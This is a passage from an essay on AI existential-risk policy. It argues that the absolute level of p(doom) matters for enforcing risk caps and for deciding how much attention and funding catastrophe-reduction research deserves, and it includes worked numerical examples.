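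The level of risk also matters to anyone who enforces a limit on it. Under a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month, an example from the AI Futures Project, compliance depends on a company's level of risk, not on how much the company could change that risk by changing course. The level is also needed to judge the cap itself, since three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. Limits are useful when a regulator doesn't trust companies to weigh the harms properly, but they can't replace a comparison of options. A total cap of 1% would forbid both the director's 12% and 4% options, and a cap of 15% would allow both. Gan's model has the same difficulty, since a system already in use can exceed the limit even if development stops completely.

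Finally, the level of p(doom) helps people decide how much attention the problem deserves before they know what can be done about it. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks, without any appeal to the distant future. Attention need not always rise with p(doom), even though a larger risk leaves more to remove. A research programme that halved the odds of catastrophe (from 1:1 to 1:2, for example) would lower a 0.1% risk by 0.05 percentage points, a 5% risk by 2.4, a 50% risk by 17 and a 95% risk by 4.5. Someone who is almost certain of doom may therefore have no more reason to fund the programme than someone who thinks the risk is about 10%.
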